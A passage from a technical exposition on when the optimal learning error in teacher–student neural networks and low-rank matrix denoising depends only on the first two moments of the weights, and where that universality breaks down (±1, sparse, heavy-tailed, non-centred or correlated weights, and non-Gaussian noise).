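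At n/d = 1.448, the exponent is zero at R ≈ 0.7 and negative at every other R below 1. The true transition is lower, at n/d = 1.249, because rare training sets with very many competitors account for most of the expected number.

For Gaussian weights the error never jumps, and with many examples it falls as about 0.44d/n. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues also found no sharp transition for sparse Gaussian weights, which are zero with some probability and Gaussian otherwise. For ±1 weights they found an algorithmic gap. Approximate message passing reaches perfect generalisation only above n/d ≈ 1.493, so for n/d between 1.249 and 1.493 the labels determine the weights but this algorithm does not find them.

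A network with a few hidden units has the same problem. With three hidden units, ±1 weights and equal readouts, each coefficient of the linear term can take only four values, ±√3 and ±1/√3. Its excess kurtosis is −2/3 at any input dimension, and a student model given these four values can use them. The central limit theorem makes the coefficients Gaussian only as the number of hidden units grows.

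### Low-rank matrices

Universality in matrix denoising also depends on a growing number of terms. If X has M columns, each entry of XXᵀ is a sum of M products, and the details of the factors' distribution average out when M is proportional to N. If X has a single column, the entry in row i and column j is the single product X_iX_j, so there is no sum to average them out.

For a single column, the mean-field equations for the factorisation phase are exact and reduce to q = 2ψ′(r) with r = λq. The error is 1 − q². For every centred distribution with unit variance, 2ψ′(r) is close to r when r is small, so q = 0 is always a solution. For Gaussian and ±1 entries, a positive solution appears when λ exceeds 1:

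| λ | Error, Gaussian entries | Error, ±1 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Universality holds trivially below λ = 1. As Barbier and colleagues explain, the data there carry a vanishing amount of information about the signal, so the best estimate is no better than a guess made without data. Once λ exceeds 1, the largest eigenvalue of the noisy matrix separates from the eigenvalues that come from the noise, whatever the distribution of the signal's entries. A spectral method that uses only the corresponding eigenvector has the same limiting error for Gaussian and ±1 entries, which is 0.75 at λ = 2 after the best rescaling. No estimator has a lower limiting error for Gaussian entries, but for ±1 entries an estimator that uses the two possible values does better.

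Even the λ at which the trivial phase ends depends on the distribution. For some sparse distributions, the data contain enough information to estimate X at some values of λ too small for the spectral method to work, but no known practical algorithm succeeds at those values.

At a fixed rank ratio, by contrast, for every λ > 0 the signal changes the whole eigenvalue distribution and the RIE does better than a guess. The agreement between Gaussian and ±1 factors at low λ is therefore informative in that model.

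### Weights with a non-zero mean

Barbier and colleagues assume centred weights in their network formula, and Q = 0 solves it only for such weights. For example, if each weight is 0 or √2 with equal probability, the second moment is 1, but two unrelated hidden units have an overlap of (E w)² = 0.5 before the student receives any data.

The effect on the output is large because every pair of units contributes. With k = 100 and equal readouts, the overlap R₃ of two unrelated networks is (1/k) × k² × 0.5³ = 12.5, and it grows in proportion to k. For centred weights it would be close to zero. The usual scaling no longer keeps the output of order one unless the readouts average to zero.

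Splitting each weight into its mean m and a centred part shows where the overlap comes from. Hidden unit i receives its own centred input u_i plus an input ms that all the units share, where s is the sum of the input's components divided by √d. The student is given m and can compute s.

For σ(x) = x², this is enough to repair the argument. The square (ms + u_i)² equals m²s² + 2msu_i + u_i². The first term is known. The second, summed over the hidden units, is a known number multiplied by a linear function of the input, which the student can learn from far fewer than d² examples. Only the centred problem remains, so two distributions with the same mean and variance should still have the same learning curve until specialisation.

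For other activations, the centred part of each unit passes through the function σ(ms + u), whose Hermite coefficients change from one input to the next. The published formula does not cover this case. The rule might still hold with the mean as an additional parameter, but nobody appears to have done the calculation.

### Heavy tails

Suppose the probability that a weight exceeds t in absolute value falls as t^(−a) for large t. If a is less than 2, the variance is infinite, so rescaling the weights cannot set it to 1.

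The argument first fails at the step that makes the hidden units alike. With unit variance, all rows of W have nearly the same length, so every unit's input has nearly the same variance. With a < 2, a few weights account for a share of a row's squared length that does not vanish as d grows. This concentration can be measured by dividing each squared weight by the sum of squared weights in its row, then adding up the squares of these shares. The result is 1/d for ±1 weights, whereas for Cauchy weights, where a = 1, it averages 1/2 in the limit of large d. The inputs to different hidden units then have very different variances, so a single set of Hermite coefficients no longer describes all the units.

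The other steps fail for the same reason. A sum over many hidden units, scaled by k^(1/a) instead of √k, tends to a non-Gaussian stable distribution. Stable distributions also replace the Gaussian in the limits of infinitely wide random networks. The eigenvalues of WᵀW, suitably rescaled, follow a heavy-tailed law that depends on a, instead of the Marchenko–Pastur law.

If a is between 2 and 4, the variance is finite but the fourth moment is infinite. The Marchenko–Pastur law still describes nearly all eigenvalues of S = WᵀW/k. But the largest of the kd weights is of order (kd)^(1/a), so some diagonal entry of S is of order d^(4/a − 1), which grows with d. A few eigenvalues therefore lie far outside the predicted range.

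It is unclear whether such outliers would change the optimal error. Semerjian restricts his conjecture to factors whose moments are all finite, and for matrix denoising, Barbier and colleagues assume that the tails fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's. A finite variance is enough for the spectral law, but the evidence that the error is universal comes from distributions with much lighter tails.

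### Very sparse weights

A sparse weight is zero with probability 1 − p and ±1/√p otherwise. It has mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment 1/p. At any fixed p, all its moments are finite and the conjecture applies, but the matrices may have to be very large before the limit describes them.

For example, with d = 200 and k = 100, the average of Tr S²/d is 3.01 for Gaussian weights, 3.03 for sparse weights with p = 0.2, and 3.98 for sparse weights with p = 0.01. The difference comes from the diagonal of S. In Semerjian's normalisation, the off-diagonal entries of the signal have a total variance of about 1, and the diagonal adds (1/p − 1)/N. With N = 200 and p = 0.01, the diagonal adds 0.495, about half as much as all the other entries together. If p shrinks as 1/d, so that each hidden unit has a fixed number of non-zero weights, this contribution does not vanish as d grows.

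Sparsity also shortens the universal phase. A weight with p = 0.01 has an entropy of 0.063 nats, compared with 0.693 for a ±1 weight. At a rank ratio of 1/2, the Gaussian information curve reaches 0.063 nats at λ ≈ 0.27 and the limit for ±1 factors at λ ≈ 9.2. By the entropy argument, universality for the sparse weight must therefore end before λ ≈ 0.27. At that signal strength, even the Gaussian optimum still has an error of 0.86. The two-moment rule is formally true for such weights but of little use, because it stops applying before the student has learned much.

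### Noise in every entry

Semerjian explains that the conjecture for matrix denoising concerns the factors and does not extend to the noise. The factors enter each observed entry only through a sum of M terms, but the noise enters each entry directly, as a single number about as large as the signal, so the whole distribution of the noise matters.

An example with one entry shows how much the noise distribution can matter. Let the signal be a standard Gaussian variable, which is approximately the distribution of an off-diagonal entry of XXᵀ when M is large, and let the noise have mean 0 and standard deviation 3. If the noise is Gaussian, the best estimate of the signal has a mean squared error of 0.90. If the noise is +3 or −3 with equal probability, the observation nearly always has the same sign as the noise, so the observer can subtract the noise and reduce the error to about 0.04. Both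 kinds of noise have the same mean and variance, and large random matrices filled with either have the same spectral law.

Non-Gaussian noise does not by itself rule out universality in the factors. Semerjian's conjecture and his degree-3 calculation both allow any noise law with finite moments. The common curve changes, however, and the RIE no longer attains it. The replica formula for networks also allows a general law for the label noise, which enters through the term that describes a single label.

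He and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses the noise distribution. The observation is Y = L + S, where L is a rotationally invariant signal and S has independent non-Gaussian entries. (This S is noise and has no connection with the quadratic matrix of a network.) The algorithm starts with an estimate of zero for L and repeats two steps:

1. Subtract the current estimate of L from Y. What remains is S plus an error that behaves like Gaussian noise, so the algorithm estimates each entry of S separately by its posterior average.
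2. Subtract the estimate of S from Y. What remains is L plus an error that again behaves like Gaussian noise, so the algorithm applies the RIE, in a version for singular values.

After each step, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the step's input from the step's output and rescales the result, which keeps the new error uncorrelated with the old one. Without this correction, the Gaussian description would fail in the next round.

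He and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 × 2,000 matrices with a signal of rank 600. The noise was zero in 85% of the entries and Gaussian in the rest, and had the same total power as the signal. Over ten trials, the measured errors closely matched the predicted ones in every round. In a harder setting, with noise in 40% of the entries and a signal of rank 470, the algorithm recovered both matrices in all ten trials within 64 rounds. A competing message-passing method that also used the correct distributions failed in all ten trials after 300 rounds.

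In their theory, exact recovery requires that the ratio of free parameters to matrix entries, plus the share of noisy entries, be below 1. For a square matrix of rank ratio g, the first term is 2g − g². In the first test the sum is 0.51 + 0.15 = 0.66. Close to the boundary, recovery also depends on the relative power of the noise, and stronger noise can help, as in the example with ±3. The predictions rest on a conjecture that the errors behave like Gaussian noise, and He and colleagues leave open whether the algorithm is ever Bayes-optimal. All their signals had Gaussian factors, so the tests do not show whether the results hold for other factor distributions.

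### Correlated weights and correlated inputs

Correlations among the inputs are equivalent to correlations among the weights. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix C, one can write x = C^(1/2)x̃, where x̃ has independent components. Then Wx = W̃x̃, with W̃ = WC^(1/2). The student's learning problem is therefore the original one with independent inputs, except that the weights within each row of W̃ depend on one another.

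Barbier and colleagues found that their formula survives this change if the activation has no quadratic term. The only modification is to replace ψ, which describes one weight, by the corresponding function for a whole row, divided by d. If the rows are Gaussian with covariance C, the new function is

ψ(r) = ½ × the average of (rs − ln(1 + rs)) over the eigenvalues s of C

Its derivative at r = 0 is zero, so Q = 0 is still a solution. For an odd activation, the error before specialisation keeps the same flat value g(1) if the average eigenvalue is 1. But the threshold changes. For a small overlap Q, aligning with the teacher lowers the entropy by Q²/4 divided by the average of s². This average is 1 for independent weights and larger for any other covariance with the same average eigenvalue, so alignment then lowers the entropy less.

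In their simulations, Barbier and colleagues used tanh(2x) with d = 150 and covariances W₀W₀ᵀ/d₀, where W₀ is a d × d₀ Gaussian matrix. The average of s² is then 1 + d/d₀, so a smaller d₀ means stronger correlations. The optimal error was lower for smaller d₀ and quickly approached its value for independent inputs as d₀/d grew.

If the activation has a quadratic term, as the ReLU does, the student must also estimate the matrix C^(1/2)Wᵀdiag(v)WC^(1/2), whose eigenvectors tend to lean towards the directions in which the inputs vary most. The matrix's distribution therefore changes under rotation even if the weights are Gaussian, so the integral over uniformly random eigenvectors no longer applies. Effective rotational invariance does not help either, because C distorts the whole matrix, whereas ±1 weights mainly affect its diagonal. Barbier and colleagues describe this case as an open problem.

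Correlations between hidden units cause a different failure. If the rows of W share a common component, they have a non-zero overlap without any data, as they do when the weights have a non-zero mean. The terms in a sum over hidden units are then not independent, so the central limit theorem does not apply in its simple form.

**A test with images.** Barbier and colleagues also used inputs from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They averaged pixels to reduce each image from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 (d = 144), then centred and rescaled the images. With 60,000 training images, the sample rate could reach about 2.9. A random teacher with Gaussian weights and the activation tanh(2x) generated the labels, so they did not indicate which digit an image showed. The student had the same architecture as the teacher.

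The measured error agreed with the prediction for Gaussian inputs of the same covariance, except at low sample rates. Barbier and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a few very large eigenvalues of the images' covariance matrix, which the theory ignores because it uses only the overall eigenvalue density. The agreement was similar for inputs generated by one layer of another random network.

The test supports replacing realistic inputs with Gaussian ones when the target is a random network. It used only Gaussian weights, so it does not show whether other weight distributions would give the same error on images.

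### Weights in trained networks

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, compared the singular values and vectors of trained networks' weight matrices with the predictions for random matrices. Most of the singular values and vectors were statistically indistinguishable from random. The exceptions were the largest singular values and their vectors, which probably carry much of what the network has learned. They also found that the tail of the singular values did not, in general, follow a power law.

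In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found spectra close to the Marchenko–Pastur law, sometimes with a few outliers, in smaller and older networks, and heavy-tailed spectra in large modern ones. They interpreted the heavy tails as a sign of correlations among the weights. A heavy-tailed spectrum therefore does not imply that the individual weights come from a heavy-tailed distribution.

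Neither kind of measurement shows that the weights are independent. Shuffling the entries of a trained matrix leaves their histogram, and so every moment, unchanged, but destroys the function the network has learned. Agreement with random-matrix predictions for most singular values is also weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because these predictions hold for many matrices with dependent entries.

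The theorems also concern the teacher's weights rather than those of a trained network. In the teacher–student model, the teacher's weights are drawn from a distribution that is given to the student. A trained network's weights result from learning and depend on their initial values, the optimiser and the data. Even if they looked independent with mean 0 and variance 1, we could not use the two-moment rule to infer how well the network had learned.

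The rule would become relevant if the trained network were itself the teacher. One could use the network to label new inputs, train students on these labels, and repeat the experiment after shuffling the teacher's weights. Shuffling preserves the weights' mean and variance, so a difference between the two learning curves would measure the effect of dependence among the weights. All the simulations described so far, including the one with MNIST images, used teachers with independent random weights.
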